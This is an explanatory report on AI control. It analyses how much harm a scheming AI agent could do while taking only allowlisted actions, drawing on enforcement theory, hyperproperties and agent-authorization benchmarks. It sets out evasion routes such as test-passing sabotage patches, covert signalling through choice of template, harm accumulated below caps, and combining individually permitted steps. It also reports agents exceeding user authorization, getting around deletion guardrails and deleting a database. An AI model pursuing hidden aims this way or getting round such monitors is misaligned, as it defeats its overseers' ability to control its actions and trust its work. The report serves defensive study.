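# How much harm a scheming AI agent could do using only approved actions

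## What the question asks

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which 29 national governments back, describes an agent as a system that adapts as it works through a complex task, uses tools and affects its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot produces text for a person to use as they choose, while some of the text an agent produces is instructions to other software, known as tool calls, to do things such as read a file, send an email or pay an invoice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent's work as a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting on the outcome and learning from it. A small error early in the loop can carry through to later actions with large effects.

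Operators can restrict an agent's tool calls because those calls have consequences. An approved action set, or allowlist, is the list of actions an agent may take. Software outside the model enforces the policy by checking each proposed action and blocking any that the policy forbids. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that does this in a typical sequence of steps. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE suspends it and gathers facts about the action, who is asking, and the earlier events that may have influenced it. FORGE then applies a set of written rules to those facts. It blocks the action if any rule denies it, and lets it run if a rule allows it and none denies it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default, which for an approved action set is to block.

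An entry on the list of approved actions can be much narrower than a whole tool. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) treats an action as a type together with its data, so a payment to one recipient is a different action from the same payment to another. One rule in Ray's running example caps the total an assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) call this principle one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on managing agents. The paper, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites guidance from public bodies in Singapore and China but notes that the principle is not yet an enforceable regulation.

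An invented example makes these terms concrete, and later arguments will return to it. A company runs a software-maintenance agent that may do four things:

- read one repository (a store of program code and its history);
- submit patches, meaning changes to that code, provided they pass the repository's automatic tests;
- send a status message chosen from eight approved templates, up to 100 times a day;
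- spend up to $200 a day on computing.

Enforcement blocks every action that isn't on the approved list. The agent cannot open a web page, write an email in its own words or look at the customer database. The list is restrictive, but the patches still go into a product that people use.

### Three different failures

The maintenance agent could break enforcement by getting data out through a path that bypasses the checking software, or by tampering with the checker. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches public sources for real incidents, reports that some existing coding agents got around guardrails against deleting files, and important files were lost as a result. Breaking enforcement is an ordinary security failure, and the remedy is better confinement.

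Enforcement could also have a fault. In this case the agent does nothing unusual, but the software allows an action that the policy forbids, because of a programming error or incorrect information. Palumbo and colleagues make their guarantee depend on two conditions. Complete mediation means that every action with an outside effect passes through enforcement before the effect occurs. Faithful observation means that the facts fed to the rules correctly describe the relevant events, identities and dependencies. Faults and breakouts often overlap in practice, since an agent that escapes may well do so through a gap in complete mediation. The case is a breakout rather than a fault if the agent exploited the gap.

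The company could also end up with damaged code or leaked secrets even if the agent takes only approved actions and the software checks every one correctly. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, because an unsafe action goes through if the policy permits it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines two systems engineering terms that help here. Verification checks that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), and validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?"). Faulty enforcement fails verification, but a system that allows harm through approved actions can pass verification and still fail validation, so more testing of the enforcement software against its own rules will not find the problem.

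The question is only how much harm a scheming agent could do with approved actions, assuming that enforcement works. This means that complete mediation holds, the software has no faults, and nothing on the list of approved actions lets the agent rewrite the list. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee excludes policies that would let an agent do so. Under this last condition, the maintenance agent's one repository cannot be the one that holds the enforcement code.

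A better list would help only up to a point. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people are justified in relying on AI systems, gives two reasons. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and it can decide only on information it observes. Enforcement controls whether the maintenance agent submits a patch, but not what happens six months later when customers run the code, and it has no direct view of why the agent wrote the patch the way it did. The paper also distinguishes governing which actions the system may take, as this kind of policy does, from guaranteeing that some condition of the world stays true. The company could remove patches from the list, but then the agent could no longer do its maintenance work.

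### Compliant runs and residual harm

A run is one stretch of an agent's work, from receiving a task to stopping. In a compliant run, the agent takes only actions in the approved action set. Residual harm is the worst damage still possible when every run is compliant.

Both definitions refer to the list as the operators wrote it, which may differ from what they wanted. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, state the intended condition as auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the authority an action *a* exercises lies within the authority *A* that the user granted. They list expressing *A* for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. An approved action set only approximates *A*, so an agent can comply with the set while exploiting the places where it permits more than *A*.

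Agents with no known hostile purpose exceed what users have authorized fairly often. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of this behaviour, found it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates between 15.4% and 23.7% depending on the model. The rates were similar whether or not the unauthorized step directly harmed safety or privacy. Agents also overstepped in runs where they completed the task, doing so in 1,209 of 6,327. These figures measure overreach on assigned tasks and are not evidence of hidden aims. They also don't show how often enforcement would have intervened, because that depends on whether someone had translated the user's wishes into a list that could be enforced.

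Residual harm is the maximum harm an agent could do using only approved actions, not the average. It covers the whole deployment, so for the maintenance agent it includes every patch, message and dollar for as many months as the company runs the agent. The definition doesn't specify which agents to consider. A maximum over every conceivable agent would include harm that no present model could cause, while a maximum over the agent actually in use requires somebody to measure what that agent can do. The two could give very different answers for the same list of approved actions.

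### Scheming as an assumption

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Under this definition, goals are misaligned if they differ from those the developers intended. The system is covert if it hides its real objectives and abilities, perhaps by seeming cooperative when observed and acting on its own goals when it is unlikely to be caught. It is strategic if it carries out multi-step plans rather than only reacting.

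Later papers define scheming differently. *Scheming in the wild* requires only that the behaviour be covert and misaligned, and uses "scheming-related" for behaviour that resembles scheming or may lead to it without meeting the definition. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents, uses a narrower definition. Its guide for annotators requires deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. The broader sense is more useful for a question about damage, because an agent that quietly did poor work for a reason unrelated to self-protection or power would fall outside *SchemeArena*'s definition but cause the company the same losses. In this report, a scheming agent is one that pursues hidden aims against its operators while appearing to cooperate.

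A scheming agent, by definition, hides its aims, so it has good reason to stay within the approved action set whenever a violation would be noticed. One would therefore expect a long record of compliant runs from either an honest agent or a patient scheming one. Compliance logs are evidence that the agent took only approved actions, but they are weak evidence about what it was trying to achieve.

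An "untrusted model" is one that people treat as possibly scheming when they make a safety argument, whatever the model is really like. Palumbo and colleagues similarly treat agents in general as untrusted components that may attempt arbitrary actions, and they make no assumptions about the agents' reasoning. The adversary in their examples is mostly an outsider who plants instructions in a document that the agent then reads. But enforcement that doesn't depend on why an agent proposed an action will handle a hijacked agent and a scheming one in the same way.

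The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Asking about residual harm means setting aside the probability that an agent has hostile aims and considering how severe the result could be if it did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming to the older search for language in apes, separates three claims that this assumption may include: AI systems may have goals that diverge from those of humans, they may tend to pursue those goals autonomously, and they may know that the goals are unwelcome and so use subterfuge to conceal them or the actions they lead to. A reader can doubt any of these claims about current models and still want to know the answer, just as a bank limits what one clerk can sign for without suspecting the clerk. For the same reason, a large estimate of residual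 harm would not be evidence that any agent is scheming.

### The routes to harm

A scheming agent that takes only approved actions could still do harm in several ways. It could do bad work, such as patches that pass the tests but make the software worse, or a bug fix that deliberately adds needless complexity, an example from *SchemeArena*'s annotation guide. It could pass hidden information through approved outputs, since even a choice among eight fixed templates can carry a meaning the operators never gave it. It could cause harm that builds up slowly, since spending $200 a day adds up to $73,000 a year without exceeding the cap on any day. It could combine permitted steps to reach a result that the operators would have refused if they had seen it whole. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant whose actions can each pass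 the check separately. It could also influence people. For instance, months of good patches could lead a reviewer into automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

Some of these routes require the agent to have more consistent goals than others. An agent can submit a badly flawed patch in a single run, but to do harm by slow accumulation it must keep the same goal from one day to the next, or at least pick up its earlier plan from somewhere. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* makes the related point that if a scheming system's goals were not especially consistent, the threat would stay local to particular deployments and would be easier to mitigate.

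People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about how much harm the routes add up to. One view is that enforcement limits harm whatever the agent wants, so safety depends on a tight list and a mechanical check outside the model, which is where Li and Zhao argue that protection belongs. A second view is that permitted actions can still add up to harm. Pandey and colleagues argue that for some policies, no check on single actions can catch this without also raising false alarms about harmless ones. A third view is that the agent's motives and abilities determine the risk. Pandey and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 can be cited in support, because the model resisted every class of failure in the test "because the model behaves, not because a monitor caught anything".

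## The view that enforcement limits harm whatever the agent wants

The case for enforcement is that operators' systems can observe an agent's tool calls but not its motives. Under complete mediation, where every action is checked, a check that depends only on the action and the history before it rules out the same actions for an honest agent, a confused one and a scheming one. People who hold this view claim that a limit on effects therefore holds whether or not the model is trustworthy.

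The theory behind this claim is older than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied which rules one program can enforce by monitoring another as it runs. According to Ray, he concluded that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a rule that can only be broken at a definite point in a single run. "The agent never spends more than $200 in a day" is a safety property. If the maintenance agent breaks it, one purchase took the day's total past $200, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run compliant again. "The agent sends nothing after the user revokes access" is another, and the first message after the revocation breaks it. To enforce either rule, a monitor has to keep track of the relevant history and refuse the action that would break the rule.

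### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider's result concerned ordinary programs. Ray adapts it to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and can contain unlimited varieties of data, such as any recipient or amount. The model centres on a gate, software that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposed actions can produce a run that breaks the rule. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence that would have followed the rule without it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that blocks everything is sound.

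Ray's Theorem 1 shows that, for any rule that at least one run could satisfy, a gate can have both qualities exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to determine, for any history so far, whether the rule has been broken. In this model, the memory consists of a fixed number of internal states, a few stored values, and running totals that the gate can keep separately for each recipient.

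The first half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and refuses any action that would break the rule. The second half shows that no gate can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. For any such rule, there is an endless run that breaks it, even though after any finite number of steps the run could still have continued into a compliant one. Transparency requires the gate to allow the next action whenever compliance is still possible, so the gate allows every action in the run, and the run breaks the rule. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute one action for another or make some decisions at random does not change which rules it can enforce.

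Ray's example of a rule outside the boundary is "Every payment is eventually confirmed." Suppose an agent pays an invoice and no confirmation has arrived. The agent hasn't broken the rule, because the confirmation could still come. That remains true however long the wait, so no finite record can show a violation. But the gate has to allow or block the payment before anyone can tell whether it will be confirmed. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was going to confirm, and if it allows the payment, it can't take the money back. Earlier theorists had described a stronger device, called an edit automaton, that holds the payment and releases it only when the confirmation arrives, but this works only for actions that can wait.

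Operators can often enforce a related rule instead. "Make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, because the agent violates it at the moment it makes the second payment. The rule limits the company's exposure to one payment at a time, though it doesn't guarantee that the first payment will ever be confirmed. On this view, much of the practical work is translating the outcomes operators want into rules that a gate can check before each action.

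Enforcing a policy is easier than analysing it in advance. Ray considers whether a given set of rules could ever block anything. For some policy languages, no program can answer this question correctly for every set of rules. A language has this problem if it includes two running totals that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero. Two such totals are enough to imitate any computer program, so a method that always answered the question could also determine whether any program halts, which is impossible. A gate could still enforce such a policy one action at a time, but the people who wrote it would have no method that always works for checking whether it could ever block anything.

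The problem becomes solvable if the totals can only rise and the rules compare each one with a fixed number, never with another total. Ray proves that a program can then solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy (the complexity class PSPACE), though it might take a long time. Two shortcuts make this possible. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the program can treat all higher values as one. Each recipient's total is also separate, so the program only has to check one representative recipient. The restricted language can still express spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to authenticate before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

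### A guarantee that leaves out the model

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that test a client's computer systems by attacking them. These agents need to be dangerous inside the agreed scope and harmless outside it, so making them less capable in general is not an option. A contract is a policy that imposes five conditions on each action. The target must be in scope, the contract must allow the type of action, no prohibition may apply, the action must fit within the remaining budget, and any declared disclosure of data must go to an authorized destination.

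In their main example, the agent may send two kinds of read-only web request to a client's subdomains, up to 10,000 in total, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. A hostile page contains a hidden instruction to send the findings to another address. If the agent tries to comply, enforcement blocks the request because the address is out of scope.

The central theorem is short. Let *P* be any finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes, and let Run<sub>*C*</sub>(*P*) be the actions that get through when enforcement applies contract *C*. Then

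Run<sub>*C*</sub>(*P*) ⊨ *C*,

which means that the actions that get through satisfy the contract. The proof goes one action at a time. An empty record satisfies the contract. When the agent proposes an action, enforcement either denies it, which leaves the record as it was, or admits it after checking that the longer record would still satisfy the contract. The record therefore satisfies the contract at every stage. David and colleagues also checked the formal core of the argument with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

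The proof makes no assumption about why the agent proposed *P*, so the theorem applies to an agent that an outsider has hijacked, one with a backdoor from its training, and one that fakes good values while pursuing others. David and colleagues say that the framework constrains agents' effects but does not solve alignment. The parts that people have to trust are the enforcement software, the points where it intercepts actions, and the contract.

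The theorem depends on the Effect Observability Assumption, which is David and colleagues' name for complete mediation of a finite list of effect types. The list has to cover everything the agent can do to the outside world, which in their example means network requests, file operations and running programs. Lean can't check that a real system meets this assumption or describes each effect correctly, so engineers have to establish both. They also have to make sure the descriptions include every disclosure the operators want to control.

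These obligations are demanding even in simple cases. If a contract allows an agent to read web pages but not submit forms, the enforcement software must identify the type of each web request. Software deep in the operating system can read an encrypted request's destination but not its type, so engineers would have to intercept the request before encryption. An error in that step would void the guarantee, even though the proof would stay the same.

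David and colleagues give another reason to check actions as they happen instead of vetting tools beforehand. If agents can acquire new tools written in a general programming language, no procedure can correctly decide for every tool whether it would ever attempt a forbidden action. Enforcement avoids this problem because it only has to recognize a forbidden action when a tool attempts it.

### Evidence from incidents and attacks

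The theorems show what enforcement can do under their assumptions. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) ask whether enforcement would have helped in practice. They argue that safety belongs in the "harness", the software that connects a model to the world. In their view, the harness should block dangerous actions and refuse to accept a task as finished without evidence that someone can check without relying on the model.

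One study reviewed 52 public safety incidents involving agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026, and concluded that a layered harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and partly prevented 11. It attributed the remaining incident, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals. In one case it discusses, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. A permission check outside the model is an obvious remedy for a failure like that.

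The figure of 40 out of 52 is weaker support for approved action sets than it looks. The classifications are judgements about what would have happened, made by people arguing for the conclusion. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident. Their harness also includes input filters, output filters, sandboxes and monitors, so a list of approved actions may play no part in many of the 40. The survey also covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so damage that an agent did quietly with approved actions would be among the least likely kinds to appear.

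The same difficulty affects one of Ng and colleagues' arguments for rules over training. They accept that agents can game formal rules, but they expect the gaming to produce visible violations that people can fix within hours, whereas a flaw in what a model learned to value can grow unseen. That expectation is reasonable for an agent that tests the limits of its permissions, but a scheming agent that uses only approved actions produces no violations to fix.

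A live test gives more direct evidence that rules outside the model resist manipulation. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system from APort Technologies, Uchibeke's own company, that checks every tool call against a written policy. The company offered a $5,000 bounty for successful attacks. Under a permissive policy, attempts to talk the model into misbehaving succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. This fits the theory, since persuading the model achieves nothing if a fixed rule still blocks the action. But Uchibeke says the system does not defend against harmful side effects of authorized actions, so the result does not show how much harm an agent could still do.

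How operators write the list also matters. A denylist names forbidden actions and allows everything else. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected about 1,700 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, that people had written for agents that run commands on a computer. They worked out which file operations each list was meant to block, used a language model to propose other commands with the same effect, and ran each command in a sandbox to confirm it. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. Fully blocking a given set of operations would have required adding 217 commands on average.

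Chen and Lin trace this fragility to the form of the list, because a denylist protects only against the actions its writers thought to include. With an approved action set, enforcement blocks any action the writers overlook, which usually makes the agent less useful and prompts a complaint from someone who needed the work done. The approved set also stays valid when someone installs new software, since new commands are forbidden by default.

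Allowlists don't avoid every cause of the problem. Chen and Lin found that people who write denylists sometimes leave off a multi-purpose command because it has legitimate uses. An operator who approves such a command for its ordinary use also approves its other uses. The advantage of an allowlist therefore depends on narrow entries, such as "send one of eight templates" instead of "send a message", and on blocking unlisted actions outright. Many command-line agents instead ask the user about unlisted actions, and Chen and Lin cite data showing that users approve 93% of such requests.

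### A limit in dollars, but none for patches

The maintenance agent from the first section may spend up to $200 a day on computing. Over 30 days, the most it can spend is

30 × $200 = $6,000.

The company can state this figure without knowing anything about the model, and the figure will still be correct if the company switches to a more capable one. Enforcement therefore limits this route to harm whatever the agent wants, so the first view is correct here.

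The calculation holds only if the cap applies to all spending together and the date comes from a clock that the agent can't influence. If the company allowed $200 a day for each of 12 approved suppliers, the limit would be $2,400 a day, or $72,000 over 30 days. If the agent could also add suppliers, there would be no limit. In Ray's model each day has its own total, so an agent that could supply false dates could spend another $200 for each one.

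Even if the clock is accurate, a cap of $200 per calendar day lets the agent spend $400 within a few minutes around midnight. A period of 30 times 24 hours that begins at noon includes parts of 31 calendar days, which raises the maximum to $6,200. The core contract of David and colleagues doesn't depend on calendar days because it counts cumulatively over the whole engagement, and they note that limits over a moving window would need an extension. A single budget would hold the company's total to $6,000, but the agent could then spend all of it on the first day.

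A loss can be large even if operators can calculate it. Uchibeke's sample policy allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, which comes to $750,000 over 30 days. These sums cover only direct losses, not any harm the agent might do with the computing it bought, which depends on its other permissions.

No comparable figure exists for patches. Each budget in an alignment contract needs a cost function, which assigns a number to an action before it takes effect. For a purchase, that number is the price, which is already in the request to buy. For a patch, enforcement can count the changed lines and files and record whether the automatic tests passed, but none of these numbers measures damage. A change to one line might do nothing, or it might expose every customer's records, and the damage could depend on who runs the code months later. The company could cap patches at ten a day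 to ensure there are no more than 300 in 30 days, but to convert that limit into a sum of money, it would need to know the most harm that one patch can do.

Ng and colleagues' second kind of safeguard, the demand for evidence, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In their example of a coding agent, the harness accepts a patch only if a tamper-evident record links the exact change to a passing run of the developers' tests, so the agent can't simply claim that the tests passed. But a bad patch can still pass, because tests don't catch every fault. Ng and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, in which 7.8% of plausible-looking patches failed the developers' test suite when researchers ran more of it than the benchmark normally uses. Those patches came from ordinary attempts to fix bugs, with no sign that any agent was trying to get a bad patch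 through.

### When the policy permits the harm

The main objection is that Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover harm that the policy permits, because it assumes that the policy "faithfully represents the user's intended behavior". This is a large exclusion for a scheming agent, which has reason to choose permitted actions.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes the weakness more sympathetically. Fixed permission checks provide "a genuine guarantee" at the boundary they govern, and their limit is "scope rather than rigor". For instance, they can permit a call after the information that justified it has gone out of date. Zabolotnii proposes adding strict conditions on the whole task, any one of which can block an action. He tested this with invented cases of a coding agent proposing to write a file. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing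 the rule, the strict version still let through 35 of the 79 that contained a planted problem, because no detector looked for those problems. Results from invented cases don't show how often real systems fail, but the limitation is general, because no decision rule, however strict, can respond to a fact that the system never collects.

Defenders of enforcement can reply that a policy that permits harm is a bad policy, and that operators can improve it. The simplest way is to narrow the permissions. David and colleagues prove that if one contract is at least as strict as another in every respect, and both count costs in the same way, then every run that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. Tightening a contract can therefore remove compliant runs but can't add any, so it can't increase the worst harm an agent could do in a compliant run. The company could bar the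 maintenance agent from code that handles payments and logins, and be sure that the change hadn't allowed any run that was previously forbidden. People would then have to maintain that code themselves.

Caps can help even when nobody can assign a monetary value to an action. The company could forbid new patches while ten are waiting for review, just as it could refuse a second payment while the first is unconfirmed. This limits how much unreviewed work the agent can have outstanding. The protection depends on the reviewers, because a bad patch stops counting toward the limit once a reviewer approves it.

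Rules can also take account of what happened before an action. Palumbo and colleagues note that an email may be safe if its content depends only on a public document, and unsafe if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, though the call to the email tool could look the same in both cases. Their system, FORGE, therefore keeps a graph of which events could have influenced which others, and its rules trace that influence through any number of intermediate steps. The rules are written in Datalog, a database language in which evaluation always finishes when the set of facts is finite, so the system always reaches a decision. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hijack agents through the material they read, FORGE kept attacks about as rare as an established information-flow tracking method did, while letting agents complete substantially more of their work.

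The maintenance company could use the same approach to block all status messages for the rest of a session once the agent has read a file containing passwords. This would stop a sequence that a check on single actions would allow. But the operators have to anticipate the sequence and describe it using facts the system records, and people who worry about combinations of permitted actions doubt that anyone can list every such sequence.

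The best available way to limit harm from the patches themselves is to separate writing code from releasing it. Ng and colleagues use this as their example of least privilege, saying that an agent that writes code should not have permission to put it into the live product. Release then becomes a separate action with its own check, which may include approval by a person. The person or system deciding on release still needs to know whether the patch is sound, which enforcement can't establish.

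## The view that permitted actions can still add up to harm

On this view, an approved action set leaves plenty of room for damage even if every theorem about enforcement holds, for two reasons. First, an action can match its entry on the list and still be wrong because of its content, purpose or timing. Second, several actions can each be acceptable but together produce a result that nobody approved.

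### Holding authority and using it properly

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, an accident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Staff gave the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

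The operating system applied its rules correctly, because the compiler had authority over the directory. But the compiler had that authority for keeping statistics, and used it to carry out a user's request, which should have relied only on the user's own authority. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He adds that the code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong when staff later gave the compiler the extra permission.

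Hardy and his colleagues did not solve the problem with better rules. Every time they allowed programs to open files in a new situation, they created security holes in programs that had been safe, and any restriction they added broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". His remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a particular file and carries the authority to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics, so the user could not make it write to the billing file by typing that file's name.

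In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that agents bring back the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for a requester who lacks it. This can happen because the model that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks, and related it to information-flow integrity, the condition that untrusted inputs don't influence trusted results.

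Capabilities protect an honest deputy from being tricked by someone else. A scheming agent knows whose authority it is using, and it may need only the authority its operators meant it to have. The maintenance agent is authorized to submit patches to one repository, and submitting a deliberately bad patch uses exactly that authority. Capabilities can limit residual harm by reducing an agent's authority, but they can't show that the agent is using its remaining authority for the purpose the operators intended.

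Narrower entries on the list of approved actions partly address this problem, but only when harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their contents, and often they don't. A request to delete an old file, for example, is the same whether or not a backup exists, but without a backup the deletion destroys the only copy.

### Approved steps in an unapproved run

The second argument is that approving every step does not amount to approving the whole. Pandey and colleagues define a compositional authorization failure in terms of a local check and a global policy, Φ. The local check permits or blocks each action based on that action and the current state. Φ expresses what the user authorized for the whole episode. When Φ is a rule about single runs, the failure is a run that violates Φ even though every action in it passes the local check. When Φ is a rule about sets of runs, the failure is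 a finite group of runs that violates Φ even though every action in those runs passes.

The global policy combines five requirements. The agent's actions must stay within the user's task (intent). What it discloses must depend only on information that its purpose entitles it to use (purpose). Its outputs must not derive from forbidden sources (provenance). Its disclosures must stay within what the user agreed to, both individually and in total (consent). Any authority delegated to it must be rechecked before it uses that authority (delegation). A monitor that records enough about a single run can enforce all of these except purpose, though it will raise some false alarms for some flows of information.

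The clearest example within a single run involves consent. A user agrees that an assistant may share a limited amount of calendar information. Each disclosure is small enough to be allowed, but together they exceed what the user agreed to. Pandey and colleagues gave such a task to an agent running Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, 60 times under each of three conditions. With no guard, the agent disclosed too much in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it disclosed too much in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit, it never disclosed too much. That guard also blocked none of the 120 control runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A second model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much under any condition, although it had the same opportunity.

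Like the $200 spending cap, the adding guard keeps a running total. It worked because somebody knew which total mattered. The guard in the middle condition was stricter than having no guard, but it made no measurable difference. No single action looked wrong, so examining each one more carefully could not help.

Harmful combinations can also form across several agents. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records across a team's messages, so that no message contained a whole record but a later agent could assemble one and propose sending it somewhere prohibited. With the proposals and policy fixed, they varied only how much the reviewing software could read. The software let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions when it read messages separately and none when it read them together. Both versions allowed 459 of 480 uses that the task required and the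 policy permitted, so reading more did not reduce usefulness here.

Zhang and colleagues built these cases to isolate a mechanism, and they say the results don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work. When language models wrote the messages themselves, a later agent recovered a prohibited record in only 3 of 60 cases, and joint review blocked all three. The low rate partly reflects weak agents, which also completed just 15 of the 60 permitted uses. When Zhang and colleagues spread a record across as many contributors as possible, the joint review software failed to connect the fragments to a known record in 19 of 168 cases, even though it had every fragment. Those proposals went ahead because the system blocked only what it could identify.

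The failures described so far are reasons to use a monitor that keeps a record of the whole run and checks its actions together. Such a monitor could still miss a violation of the purpose requirement, because the violation may not appear in any single run.

### A violation that no single run contains

The idea behind this claim comes from research on military and government computers, where people with different clearances shared a machine. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a rule called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. To state this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. For each user *u* in the second group, the rule requires

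output<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) = output<sub>*u*</sub>(purge(*w*)).

The rule compares what *u* saw in run *w* with what *u* would have seen if the first group had done nothing. That second run may never have happened, so an observer can't learn what *u* would have seen in it by watching all of *w*.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of such rules. An ordinary rule defines a set of acceptable runs, and a system obeys the rule if all its runs are in that set. The paper's example is "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file", which a monitor can check one run at a time. A hyperproperty instead defines which sets of runs are acceptable, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on which others the system could produce. For example, a rule might require the average response time over all runs to be below one second. A slow run doesn't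 break this rule if enough of the others are fast.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if any violation can be proved with at most *k* runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all of them across its runs. If each of *k* runs outputs a different share, each run looks harmless on its own, but together they break the rule. When *k* is 1, the definition reduces to the safety properties that enforcement can handle.

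In another of their examples, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so knowing them reveals nothing about the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the first could have produced, yet it reveals the secret every time. Similarly, limiting the maintenance agent to eight approved status messages doesn't control what determines its choice among them, so the limit alone can't rule out a leak.

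Pandey and colleagues illustrate the two-run failure with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share which slots are free, but not to let the reasons for busy slots affect what it tells other people. In the first run, one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second run, the only change is that the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable on its own. Comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the confidential reason, and anyone who knows this could learn something from the offer.

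Their purpose rule makes this precise. For any two runs *t* and *t*′ of the agent,

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′)).

Here low(*t*) is the task and any other unprotected input, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context the agent can read. The function *D* extracts the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to use, which here is the list of free slots. The disclosure is obs(*t*), and *α* keeps only the features that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. In words, if two runs match in everything the agent is entitled to use, they must also match in what the agent discloses.

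The impossibility proof starts by comparing any single run with itself. The two disclosures are equal, so every run obeys the rule when considered alone. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, which means it detects no violations. This holds regardless of how the monitor reaches its decisions or how capable it is.

The result applies only when the agent has some discretion and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the approved actions required the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, the free slots would determine the offer, and a monitor could check that by watching one run. Operators can therefore prevent this kind of harm wherever they can do without the agent's discretion. A monitor that was allowed false alarms could block every disclosure once the agent has read the confidential reasons, but it would then stop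 an honest assistant from scheduling most meetings. The severity of this trade-off depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

Comparing runs also leaves some uncertainty. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so an honest assistant might offer slot 10 once and slot 11 the next time by chance. The appropriate rule for such a model is that the probabilities of its disclosures must not depend on the protected information. Pandey and colleagues show that any finite sample of runs could come from an agent that obeys this rule or from one that breaks it slightly, so an auditor can gather evidence of a leak but can't be certain whether there is one.

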